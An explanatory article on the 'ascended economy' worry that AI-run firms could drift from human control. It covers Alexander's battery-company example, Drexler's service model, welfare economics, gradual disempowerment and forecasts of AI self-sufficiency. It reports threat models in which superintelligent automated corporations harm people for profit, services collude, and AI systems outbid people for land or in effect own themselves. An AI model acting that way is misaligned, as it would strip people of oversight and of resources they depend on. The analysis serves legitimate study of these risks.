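# The ascended economy: how markets run by many AI systems could slip from human control

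## What an ascended economy is

An ascended economy is one that no longer depends on people or serves them, because AI systems do its work, run its firms, invest its capital and buy most of its output. The term comes from *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and describes a feared future that does not exist today. The fear is that people could lose control of AI without any AI system rebelling. Many systems would each pursue an ordinary local goal, such as one company's profit, and their combined effect would gradually become something no person would have chosen.

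### The battery company

Alexander explains the idea with the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but the people in and around it all have their own reasons for taking part. He then removes these people from the example.

The first person to be replaced is the inventor, who believed that technology could improve the human race. A genetic algorithm, which varies a set of designs at random and keeps whichever score best, takes over his job. The change is profitable if the program finds better batteries for less than his salary, but it leaves nobody in the design office who cares what batteries are for.

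Robots then replace the workers, who wanted to support their families, once robot labor costs less than human labor. Alexander considers this the least strange part of the story, since many industries have already made this change.

A chief executive who wants a really big yacht gives his company a human purpose, though not a noble one. The company loses that purpose when an algorithm replaces him. Replacing him is profitable if the algorithm makes better decisions than he did. Alexander's closest example in 2016 was the DAO, an investment fund without managers that allocated its money by members' votes. He conceded that algorithms of the time could not make difficult business decisions.

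Next, an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund replaces the shareholders, who were saving for a comfortable retirement. Human fund managers grow rich by keeping a share of the money they handle, so an automated fund that keeps nothing has an advantage even if it invests no better. It is less clear that this step removes a human purpose from the firm. Somebody presumably put money into the fund and may be saving for retirement too, with one more layer between them and the firm.

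The last human removed is the customer, a suburban mother who bought a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies. Alexander doesn't explain why this switch would be profitable. The obvious reason is that haulage firms place bigger orders, and a battery maker sells to whoever has the money. This step differs in kind from the others because a board can dismiss an inventor on its own, but the final consumer disappears only if the rest of the economy has changed as well.

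Alexander imagines an economy in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other algorithm-run companies. The companies open mines, lay railways and build factories for robots, and every growth statistic looks healthy. He calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

The example is persuasive because no step in it is reckless. An owner who cares about returns would approve each replacement on its merits. The example gives reasons why people might stop being needed inside the firm, but it doesn't show that they would stop benefiting from it. As long as the firm's ultimate shareholders are human, the robots' profits belong to them.

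### Where the idea came from

Alexander first told the story in his *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson. The book forecasts a world of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems are cheap to copy, so they compete for work until most earn only enough to keep running, while the economy doubles in size every year, month or even day. Alexander, unlike Hanson, regards this as a dystopia. He placed it partway along a line from the present world to a fully ascended economy: first ems with leisure, then ems without it, then ems whose employers have edited out every thought unrelated to the job.

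Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that human traits are more useful than this implies. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who attend to office politics often beat people who attend only to the task. These habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to repurpose them than to remove them. He offered no assurance about the long term. His reply is fair for ems, which start as copies of people, but it offers little reassurance about the battery company, whose genetic algorithm never had human traits to preserve.

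The review and the later essay also differ on whether humans remain in the economy. In the review, the battery story ends with no humans left, because keeping them is inefficient. Readers objected, and in *Ascended Economy?* Alexander dropped that ending and argued for the opposite conclusion. The earliest companies had to sell to people, later companies had to sell to those companies, and people put up the original capital. Every chain of companies should therefore still lead back to human owners and customers, unless something goes wrong by accident. (He adds "is this right?" in brackets.) One such accident would be a steel company and a mining-robot company that need only each other.

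Alexander describes the whole picture as "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land, but says he may have misread him. On his reading, Land thinks the economy itself is acquiring something like agency, with growth as its imperative, and does not object to this. In the review, Alexander associates the phrase "ascended economy" with Land.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar danger earlier. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he also thought artificial minds might lack consciousness if it did not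 help them earn wages. If such minds replaced people, the world could be extremely rich with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom's worry is about who, if anyone, is left to have experiences, whereas Alexander's later version can come true with eight billion people alive and well, so long as they no longer control the economy.

Alexander's forecast depended on four conditions. He took three from Hanson: AI reaches human level, no sudden "intelligence explosion" follows in which one system improves itself beyond everyone's reach, and the economy grows fast. He added a fourth, that AI programs rather than ems do most of the work. If all four held, he thought the world would end up with something like an ascended economy, and that the first couple of years probably would not be so bad. But he did not expect them all to hold. "I don't think the future will be like this," he wrote. He thought superintelligence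 was too unstable for an economy to have time to form around it, and expected the intelligence explosion to happen while the system was still in the laboratory.

### Services in place of a single mind

Alexander says little about what the AI systems in his economy would be like. The most detailed description that might fit them is in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought AI would more naturally keep growing as it already was, as a widening collection of services. Much earlier writing on advanced AI had instead pictured a single general system with its own goals, which rewrites itself until it outclasses humanity.

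Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, which ends when the text has been translated. A very good translator might need to know physics, history and psychology, but that knowledge wouldn't give it goals beyond the translation. An AI agent, in contrast, acts over many steps with little supervision, for example to buy, negotiate or write software. Drexler's model also allows for agents, as long as their jobs are bounded.

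One of the services develops new services. Suppose a hospital requests a system to schedule its deliveries. One service interprets the request and another clarifies it with the hospital. Others propose designs, build and test them, and monitor the finished scheduler so that the next version corrects its mistakes. Drexler argues that AI can automate AI research piece by piece, because that research consists of human tasks that AI can automate piece by piece, and that each advance speeds up the next. No system has to rewrite itself, because the systems that develop products are separate from the products. In the limit, the services together cover everything a general AI could do, which is why he calls the model Comprehensive AI Services.

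He thought this safer than one unified agent for several reasons. A system with a bounded task and a bounded time to do it gains nothing from protecting itself or gathering resources. Developers can test a stable component before they release it. They can also have one service propose a plan and a rival criticise it, and Drexler argued that collusion between services is fragile and easy to disrupt. Even strong optimisation can restrain a system, since capabilities that its task does not require cost money. Drexler gives the example of a racing car, which cannot carry a load of passengers.

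It is still disputed whether AI will consist of services or of one unified system. If Drexler is right that it will consist of services, his argument holds for the components, and the battery company could be made entirely of them, such as a design service, a purchasing service and a service that steers the robots. Each service would stop when its task ended, but the company would carry on. Drexler recognised this, remarking that the drives bounded services lack, such as acquiring resources, would come naturally to the human organisations that employ them. He also warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and that people might deliberately build open-ended "money-maximizers".

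Drexler and Alexander disagree about the chief executive's role. Drexler expected competition to push people to give AI systems fast, tactical decisions, such as trades and missile guidance, but not strategic ones. He argued that strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and that a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. Senior people will want to keep their authority, so he expected them to keep it. He may be right, but his argument holds only if the person at the top does more than approve the first option, and if rivals gain little by letting AI systems make the strategic decisions themselves.

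### Pressure without a location

In Drexler's picture, both the restrained component and the acquisitive organisation involve optimisation pressure. This is the tendency of a process to push the world towards states that score well on some measure, whether or not anyone chose that measure.

The pressure that shapes a single AI system comes from an identifiable team of developers. They pick a measure, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until it scores better. If the result is bad, the team can try to fix it by changing the measure, retraining the system or switching it off.

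Suppose nine of ten battery companies replace their inventors with software, while the head of the tenth keeps her inventor because she likes him. Her batteries cost slightly more. Over some years buyers and lenders drift towards the other nine, and eventually the typical battery company has no inventor, although she never changed her mind and nobody ordered her to. Thousands of separate choices about where to buy and lend have moved the industry towards whatever earns the most. This is *distributed* optimisation pressure, which arises from many actors and the way markets and institutions select among them, rather than from any single system. Real markets select less cleanly than this, and customers may well pay extra for a battery invented by a person. The example shows only that an industry can move in a particular direction without anyone directing it.

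The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, studies the case of an "ecosystem" of AI systems and services in which no single one has the power to take over. One of its open research questions is whether patterns could emerge there that acquire a certain agency and begin to pursue goals of their own. The group calls such patterns "molochs".

Researchers call a world of this kind, with many powerful AI systems and none dominant, *multipolar*. The better-known fear is of takeover by a single AI that has a goal people do not share and enough ability to impose it. The natural remedy is to give that system the right goal or to contain it. One commenter on the Prague group's announcement insisted that this problem, between the developers and one AI, is vastly harder and more lethal than all the others. In deliberate misuse, a person directs an AI system toward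 a bad purpose, and the remedies are to deny that person access or to punish them. People could lose control of an ascended economy even if every firm obeyed the law and every AI system did what its owner asked.

Alexander's own essay mixes the ascended economy with the more familiar story of an AI takeover. By its third part, the automated corporations are superintelligent, and he wonders whether one of them might destroy South America to make a profit. The distinctive worry about an ascended economy is that humans could lose control of it even if no individual system is hostile or out of its owner's control.

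### What the worry claims

That worry contains three claims: that nobody intends the outcome, that nobody understands it, and that nobody can reverse it. Some of these can be true while others are false.

Lack of intention is the easiest to believe and the least alarming, since nobody intends a traffic jam or the price of bread either. Lack of understanding is more serious, because people who cannot tell what an economy is doing will notice late that it has stopped serving them. But they might still be able to shut parts of it down, just as a doctor can stop a drug without knowing why it harms the patient. Whether people can reverse the drift matters most, because even a perfect understanding of the economy would not save them if they couldn't. If they can reverse it with losses they are willing to accept, an ascended economy is a harmful mistake but one they can correct.

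People now steer an economy through five roles. Workers can refuse a task or quit. Managers can turn down a profitable plan they find repugnant. Owners decide what happens to the profits, and customers decide what is worth making. Regulators can forbid what all the others would allow. Alexander doubted that regulators would keep this power. He gave the example of a ride-hailing program that has no company behind it and pays for its computing power in digital currency. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the program it would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

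The roles also support one another. Workers spend their wages as customers, and taxes on wages and profits pay for regulators, so the loss of one role can weaken others. But a state that still collects taxes and can enforce its laws could give people shares in the automated firms, making them owners and customers even if no firm would hire them.

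## What a market economy optimises, and for whom

How much people would lose by giving up their roles in the economy depends on what the economy does with the resources they no longer direct. Economists can describe this fairly exactly. In a market, each buyer seeks the best bundle of goods she can afford, each firm seeks its most profitable plan, and prices move until supply equals demand. Economists call the result a *competitive equilibrium*, and it solves an optimisation problem even though nobody computes it.

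### The welfare theorem

By the *first welfare theorem*, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods and work would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem applies only when no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, there is a market for everything people care about, people know what they are trading, and there is always something they would like a little more of. It also requires that there be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction.

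To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have bought it and had money left for something else they wanted. Together, the new bundles cost more than everyone's combined wealth, including profits. But firms already make the largest profits they can at these prices, so no production plan yields goods worth that much, and the better arrangement is impossible.

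Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. If one person owns everything and everybody else owns nothing, the result is still efficient as long as giving anything away would make the owner worse off.

### Negishi's weights

The economist Takashi Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, described more exactly whom a market serves. Imagine a planner who gives each consumer a weight and looks for the allocation that makes the weighted sum of their utilities

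α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

as large as the economy's resources and technology allow. Here U₁ is the first consumer's utility, a number for how well she likes what she gets, and α₁ is her weight. Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium is always the maximum of such a sum. Each consumer's weight is one divided by her marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from one more dollar.

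A shopper buys each good until the utility of one more unit equals its price times her marginal utility of income. The planner distributes each good so that the utility of one more unit, multiplied by the recipient's weight, is the same for everybody. This weighted utility is the good's scarcity value. If each person's weight is one over their marginal utility of income, the planner's rule is the same as the shopper's, with market prices as the scarcity values.

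Negishi himself wanted to prove that an equilibrium exists. His method starts from arbitrary weights, finds the planner's best allocation, and checks whether each consumer could afford her allotment at the resulting prices. It then lowers the weights of consumers who overspend and raises those of consumers with money left over. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights balances every budget. *Pure exchange model solved with EMP, SJM, and CGE* (2009), a worked model for the GAMS software, includes a numerical version with three traders and three goods. It recalculates the weights from each new set of prices until the weights stop changing.

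An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has plenty, so richer people get larger weights. The think tank Equitable Growth wrote in its *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper that the desires of the people with the least need count the most.

With logarithmic utilities, each consumer's weight is proportional to her wealth. Suppose her utility is a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + …, where the x's are the amounts of each good she consumes and the a's are fixed numbers that add up to one. She then spends the fraction a₁ of her income on the first good, a₂ on the second, and so on, whatever the prices. Substituting those purchases into the formula gives a utility of log M plus terms that do not depend on M, where M is her income. Her marginal utility of income is the slope of log M, which is 1/M. Her weight is the reciprocal, M, or her share of total income once the weights are scaled to add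 up to one. The model covers a single period in which people live off what they own, so her income equals her wealth, and a consumer with nine times her neighbour's wealth has nine times the weight.

The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call this "one dollar, one vote". They also give a reason for using the logarithm, based on Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding in psychology that the smallest change a person notices is roughly proportional to the amount already there. A starving person notices the first dollar's worth of bread, but someone whose daily consumption costs $500 is unlikely to notice a 501st dollar. If each just-noticeable change counts as one unit of utility, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption.

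The weights don't imply a motive. Under Negishi's assumptions, every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so his result adds to the welfare theorem mainly by identifying which sum a market maximises. The weights also depend on how one measures utility, and many economists deny that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. Argenziano and Gilboa don't blame trade for the inequality in the weights. They object that markets take as given what people own before they trade.

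### Bidding for land

An invented example shows how the weights would work in an automated economy. People spend 30% of their income on land, for homes, gardens, farms and parks. AI-run firms spend 5% of theirs on it, for data centres and factories. The amount of land is fixed, and each group gets land in proportion to what it spends. If people hold a share s of all income, their share of the land is

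0.30s ÷ (0.30s + 0.05(1 − s)).

With a total income of 100, the sum comes out as follows.

| People's share of income | People spend on land | AI-run firms spend on land | People's share of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 0.5 | 27 ÷ 27.5 = 98% |
| 10% | 3 | 4.5 | 3 ÷ 7.5 = 40% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 4.95 | 0.3 ÷ 5.25 = 5.7% |

With a tenth of the income, people still hold two fifths of the land because they care about land more than the firms do. But they end up with very little of it because other buyers outbid them, although nobody seized any and their own tastes never changed.

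Even if the economy grows, people can end up with much less land. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 90% to 1%. Total income rises from 100 to 10,000, and people's income rises from 90 to 100. They have 11% more money but 94% less land, because the price of land has risen nineteenfold. Goods that factories can make in any quantity might have become so cheap that people live well in other respects, but the supply of land is fixed.

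Real households wouldn't keep to a fixed 30%. If homes and food became scarce, they would cut back on other things, which would soften the fall. But if people received only 1% of all income, they would get only 17% of the land even if they spent everything on it.

The example also treats AI-run firms as if they were consumers. In Negishi's model, firms keep no income. Their profits go to the people who own them, and the weighted sum includes only people's utilities. If the firms in the table bought land only to make things for human customers, their purchases would still serve people. The last column is a loss only if some income stays with the firms and never returns to a human owner or buyer. This would be true of Alexander's steel company and mining-robot company, which need only each other. Competition, and who saves and reinvests, could shrink people's share of income over time.

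### Pressure without a goal

Actual markets fall short of the theorem's conditions, and some of the gaps could widen with AI. A firm that runs its machines on dirty power pays for the fuel but not for its neighbours' illnesses, so it burns more than any weighted sum of everyone's utilities would justify. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives examples closer to AI, such as surveillance and the manipulation of shoppers. In another, a manager's recommendation system keeps users engaged, as he intended, but also polarises the country. When he finds out, he leaves the system unchanged because he bears none of the harm.

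They also count falling wages as an externality when AI displaces workers. Economists call this kind *pecuniary*, because it works through prices. The worker's loss is real, but her employer gains what she loses, so under the theorem's assumptions the market is still efficient. The sum it maximises now gives the employer more weight and the worker less. Pollution, by contrast, makes a market miss its maximum. The distinction is less clear in practice, because markets rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, equilibria are generally inefficient, and a government that knows no more than anybody else could still improve on them.

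Monopoly breaks the assumption that nobody can move prices. A monopolist keeps the price up by selling less than buyers would pay for. Negishi's proof also excludes increasing returns, where each extra unit gets cheaper to make. AI software seems to have increasing returns, since a model costs a lot to develop and little to copy. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) thinks AI could produce unprecedented market power if advanced systems continue to require large investments and secret know-how. He writes that a few companies might control much of the world's cognitive workforce.

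A further result concerns whether an economy as a whole behaves as if it had preferences. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount on offer at given prices. They showed that even if every person is perfectly rational, excess demand has to meet only a few conditions. It changes without jumps as prices change, and it stays the same if every price doubles. Its total value across all goods is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. If there are at least as many people as goods, almost any pattern that meets these conditions is the excess demand of some economy of rational people.

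For example, when land gets cheaper it becomes a better buy, but landowners get poorer. If the landowners are also the people who like land most, total demand for land can fall along with its price. A shopper with a steady ranking of outcomes picks the best one she can afford, so her choices are consistent. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that the choices of a whole economy need not be consistent in that way. There may be several equilibria, each efficient and each with its own weights, and prices may never settle at any of them.

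This is compatible with Negishi's result. Each equilibrium maximises a sum, but the sum depends on prices and incomes, so it changes when they do. In the land example, while people hold 90% of income, total spending looks like that of a single buyer who puts 27.5% of his budget into land. Once they hold 10%, it looks like that of a buyer who puts 7.5% into land, and no single buyer's tastes explain both shares.

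The theorem makes it a poor default to assume that the economy is an emerging agent, a view Alexander attributed to Nick Land, though it doesn't refute that view. Korinek and Balwit call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. Firms often meet that loose standard, but an economy would meet it only if one revised its supposed goal whenever incomes changed. Optimisation pressure doesn't require a goal, however. People in the example lost most of their land even though neither the buyers nor the economy had a preference about where humans should live.

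### How economies have stayed useful to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets, which give weight to money, have served ordinary people as well as they have because people are both the consumers and the workers. Citing data published in 2024, it puts consumer spending at about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, and labour's share at about 60%. (These add up to more than 100% because the first is a share of what is spent and the second is a share of what is earned, and the same money is counted in both.) The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee. A shopper can buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, maintain the system that supplies it. She has money to spend mainly because she also does paid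 work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep this system in line with what they want. One is explicit control, in which people deliberately boycott companies, go on strike, buy products that match their values, prefer jobs in some industries over others, and give money to causes. All of this weakens if AI systems can do the work and people hold a smaller share of the money. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and a company that people refuse to join on moral grounds can use AI workers instead.

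People exert implicit control without intending to, and Kulveit and colleagues consider it the more important kind. A mine that can't find workers has to raise its wages or make its shafts safer, and a bakery has to sell bread that people like. Millions of ordinary decisions about what to buy and where to work steer production towards human wants. They point out that this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

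The same fact makes the claim hard to test. Their figures show that people do much of the work and buy most of the output, but not how much this protects them. Slave plantations depended entirely on human labour, yet their owners treated the labourers atrociously. Workers gain leverage from an employer's need for them only if they can refuse or leave. Demand from human customers can also sustain harmful industries, and Kulveit and colleagues mention human trafficking as an example. The modest version of their claim seems right: firms that need free workers and willing customers have a reason to please them, and lose that reason if they stop needing them. States have had a similar reason to look after their taxpayers.

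### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper describes two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today, through investments or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Growth is fast and the economic statistics look excellent. Eventually, almost all economic activity could go into AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that no human understands or has any use for. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity would no longer decide how its resources are used. Not everyone will agree, since a person who has interesting company and a comfortable house that nobody can take away might not care what share of world output goes to data centres.

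In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other customers pay more. Financial markets could become so fast, and the economy so complicated, that humans can't take part in economic decisions. The paper compares people in that state to cattle on an industrial farm.

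The danger of being outbid is the clearest of these because it has a simple test. People are in trouble if the prices of necessities rise faster than their incomes. In the land example, their income grew by 11% while the price of land rose nineteenfold. The income figures show only a relative loss, but the loss is close to absolute for anyone who needs somewhere to live. The worry about supply chains adds less than it appears to. A grocer whose customers have as much money as before can keep selling to them unless his rent, electricity or freight costs more, and the cause would then again be scarce land and energy. The comparison with cattle is about losing control rather than going hungry, since farmers feed their cattle.

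A person could also have plenty of some things and be unable to afford others. Kulveit and colleagues expect thinking, entertainment and some medicines to be cheap in such an economy. Somebody might have a tutor available at any hour and a lifetime of absorbing virtual worlds, but no prospect of renting a flat.

### If people own the machines

Economists readily reply that wages are only one kind of income. If AI drives wages down, the money that used to go to workers goes to the owners of machines, land and firms, who keep their purchasing power. In Negishi's model, a consumer's income is the value of what she owns plus her share of each firm's profits. Humans own every firm in the model, so together they receive all the income whether or not any of them works.

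The land example supports this reply up to a point. Suppose people have no wages and no shares but own all of the land. At the spending rates in the table, rent would bring them 6.7% of total income. They would use 30% of the land themselves and lease the other 70% to AI-run firms. That is a long way from today's position, but they would lease the land by choice, because each of them would rather have the rent than the extra space. If they also owned the firms, they would receive all of the income.

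The reply therefore depends on people owning the capital, and for most people to benefit, ownership must also be widely spread. Suppose a hundred people have a combined income of 100. Wages make up 60 of this, shared equally, and ten people own all the capital and receive the other 40. The ninety without capital have 54 between them. If AI takes over all the work and total income stays the same, the ten owners receive 100 and the ninety receive nothing. All the income still goes to humans, but nine tenths of them no longer count in the sum that the market maximises. A larger economy would not help the ninety either, because they have no claim on any of its income.

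Carvalho examines a severe case of this. He argues that owners have always needed other people's labour, and that capable AI and robots would end that dependence just as the size and global reach of AI companies concentrated ownership in a few hands. He calls this a tail risk and does not forecast it. It requires AI to advance quickly and the leading companies to keep their rivals out, and he treats cheap, widely available AI as a separate scenario. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, in which case even total human income would shrink.

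The *second welfare theorem* offers a remedy. Under somewhat stricter assumptions than the first theorem requires, a competitive market can produce any efficient outcome, provided that someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. A society that disliked the market's weights could therefore change them by changing who owns what, and leave the rest to trade. But a government would have to redistribute wealth without altering anyone's behaviour, and it seldom knows enough about individuals to do that. An equal grant of shares to every adult would avoid part of the problem, since nobody could get a bigger grant by working less. Existing owners would still have to give up the shares or pay for them, and anyone who later sold their shares and spent the money would again depend on a wage.

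## Whether production could continue without human workers or customers

If people own the machines, they receive the machines' earnings, unless some firms stop needing anything that people own or buy. Alexander's steel company and mining-robot company would be such firms. The robot company buys steel to make mining robots, and the steel company buys the robots to mine ore for making steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so both could keep growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. They form a *closed loop*, a set of firms that supply all of one another's inputs and buy all of one another's outputs. Alexander said he didn't understand economies well enough to judge whether a whole self-sustaining economy could form such a loop, but "I guess you only need one".

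A loop like this would have to be physically possible, and somebody would have to create it or let it form. Evidence that it is possible is only weak evidence that it will happen, since people could build many things that nobody wants.

### Steel and robots

Economists have a standard way to test whether a set of industries can sustain itself. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, John von Neumann (1945) described an economy that makes goods mostly out of other goods. Each production process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and yields fixed amounts of others one period later. Everything beyond the necessities of life goes back into production. He asked how fast such an economy can grow if the output of every good grows at the same rate.

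Von Neumann's model includes workers, but it assumes that their number can expand without limit and treats their necessities as one more input to production. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, remarks that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. This description fits robots better than people, because factories can make more robots.

Suppose the two companies use up these amounts (the numbers are invented):

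| | To make one unit of steel | To make one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0 | 0.9 |
| Robots used up | 0.4 | 0 |

If the companies start with 90 units of steel and 60 robots, the steel is enough for 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 new robots, and the robots can produce 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 units of steel. In the next period, the 100 robots produce 250 units of steel, and the 150 units of steel are made into 167 robots. As long as the companies reinvest everything, output grows by a factor of 1.67 each period.

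The matrix in the table determines the growth rate. To make 150 units of steel and 100 robots, the companies use up 90 units of steel and 60 robots, or 60% of each amount. This ratio, 0.6, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which in a two-good loop is the square root of the product of the two requirements, √(0.9 × 0.4). If the companies reinvest everything they make, output grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, each period. They need only 60% of their output to produce the same amount again. If they gave the other 40% to people each period, the economy would stay the same size. If they gave away 20%, it would grow by a third each period.

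If a robot instead takes 3 units of steel to build, the 0.4 robots that go into a unit of steel contain 1.2 units of steel, so the companies use up more steel than they make. The eigenvalue rises to 1.10 and output shrinks by about 9% each period, even if people take nothing. This is consistent with von Neumann's proof, which shows that every economy of the kind he modeled has a definite growth factor, but not that the factor is greater than one.

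He also proved that the growth factor equals the interest factor, the amount an investor gets back for each dollar put in. In the version that grows, a robot trades for 1.5 units of steel. The robot company turns 0.9 units of steel into a robot worth 1.5 units, and the steel company turns 0.4 robots, worth 0.6 units of steel, into one unit of steel. Both companies earn 67% a period, so they would be excellent investments even with no human customers.

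### An input that only people can supply

Suppose every robot also needs an hour's adjustment by a human technician, and the technicians can work a total of 200 hours in each period. The companies make 100 robots in the first period and 167 in the second. In the third, they have enough steel for 278 but can make only 200, and they can never make more than that in a period. If the technicians leave, the companies can't make any robots, and steel production ends once the existing robots have worn out.

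QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* calls a set of goods an *independent subset* if every good in it can be produced without consuming anything from outside the set. Steel and robots were such a set until producing them required the technicians. In Michio Morishima's 1960 version of the model, described in HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption*, every process requires some labour, so no set of goods can be independent of people, however productive its machines are. The definition covers only inputs, so an independent set of goods isn't necessarily a closed loop. Firms that need nothing from people might still sell most of their output to them.

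Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a few tasks that still needed people would hold growth back less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. By then, he expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks too.

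His arithmetic is right if the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which is more plausible for loading a truck than for repairing a chip-making machine. But his argument is about growth, and even an economy that had grown twentyfold would stop if it still needed people for one task in 20 and they refused to work. Those people would therefore keep a good deal of leverage over it.

### The same calculation for a real economy

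Binder applied von Neumann's method to the United States. He used government tables for 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the machines and buildings each holds. Because machines last for years, he counted them as a stock that gradually wears out. He also assumed that robots and computers replaced all human workers. If this economy reinvested everything, its physical output could double roughly every year. If it reinvested half, both its output and the goods flowing to people would double every 20 months.

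The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder's more technical account, puts the cost of a robot body at $30,000. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years. He repeated the exercise for other rich countries, with labour costing nothing, and found broadly similar growth rates. By this measure, modern industry passes the same test as the first steel and robot companies.

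The calculation assumes AI that can do all the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder writes that current systems are not close to this and that he has failed to automate his own job. An Effective Altruism Forum user reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, which seems fair.

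### How close machines are to looking after themselves

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. An AI population is *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to maintain power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build the robots that do all this. They must already be running the equipment, or have enough robots to take over before the power fails; it isn't enough to be capable of the work. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

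The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee agreed that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but not about why. Cotra thinks the problem is mainly their brains, which are improving fast, while Lee thinks it is mainly their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

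The economics of replacing workers with robots depend heavily on how long the robots last. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. Lee worries about robots that go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If the repair cost as much as a new robot, the $30,000 machine would have done only about $5,000 worth of work. Robots are becoming more affordable. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, though a robot at that price can't yet do a worker's job.

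Lee also expects human knowledge to be hard to replace. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that chip companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently clever system could relearn it by trial and error. Both replies are plausible, but the second assumes the systems can keep running while they learn.

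An economy that needs people's manual labour but not their judgement is easier to imagine. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note for the organisation Forethought that they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage in which AI systems direct human labourers. They argue that this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that build more robot factories would come next. They tentatively estimate that such factories could double the number of robots in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Lee can picture workers with cameras and earpieces doing whatever an AI tells them, a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Such workers could still strike, but they might not understand production well enough to run it themselves.

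Lee thinks that even this arrangement would take a very large number of people, because the odd jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track how that number shrinks, which would be more useful than another forecast of when the dependence will end.

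### Energy, ore and chips

A fully automated economy would also need far more electricity and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder's study of how today's economy could become one that grows at full speed, identifies energy as the slowest of the most important industries to expand, because power stations take a lot of capital and the industry is already large. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

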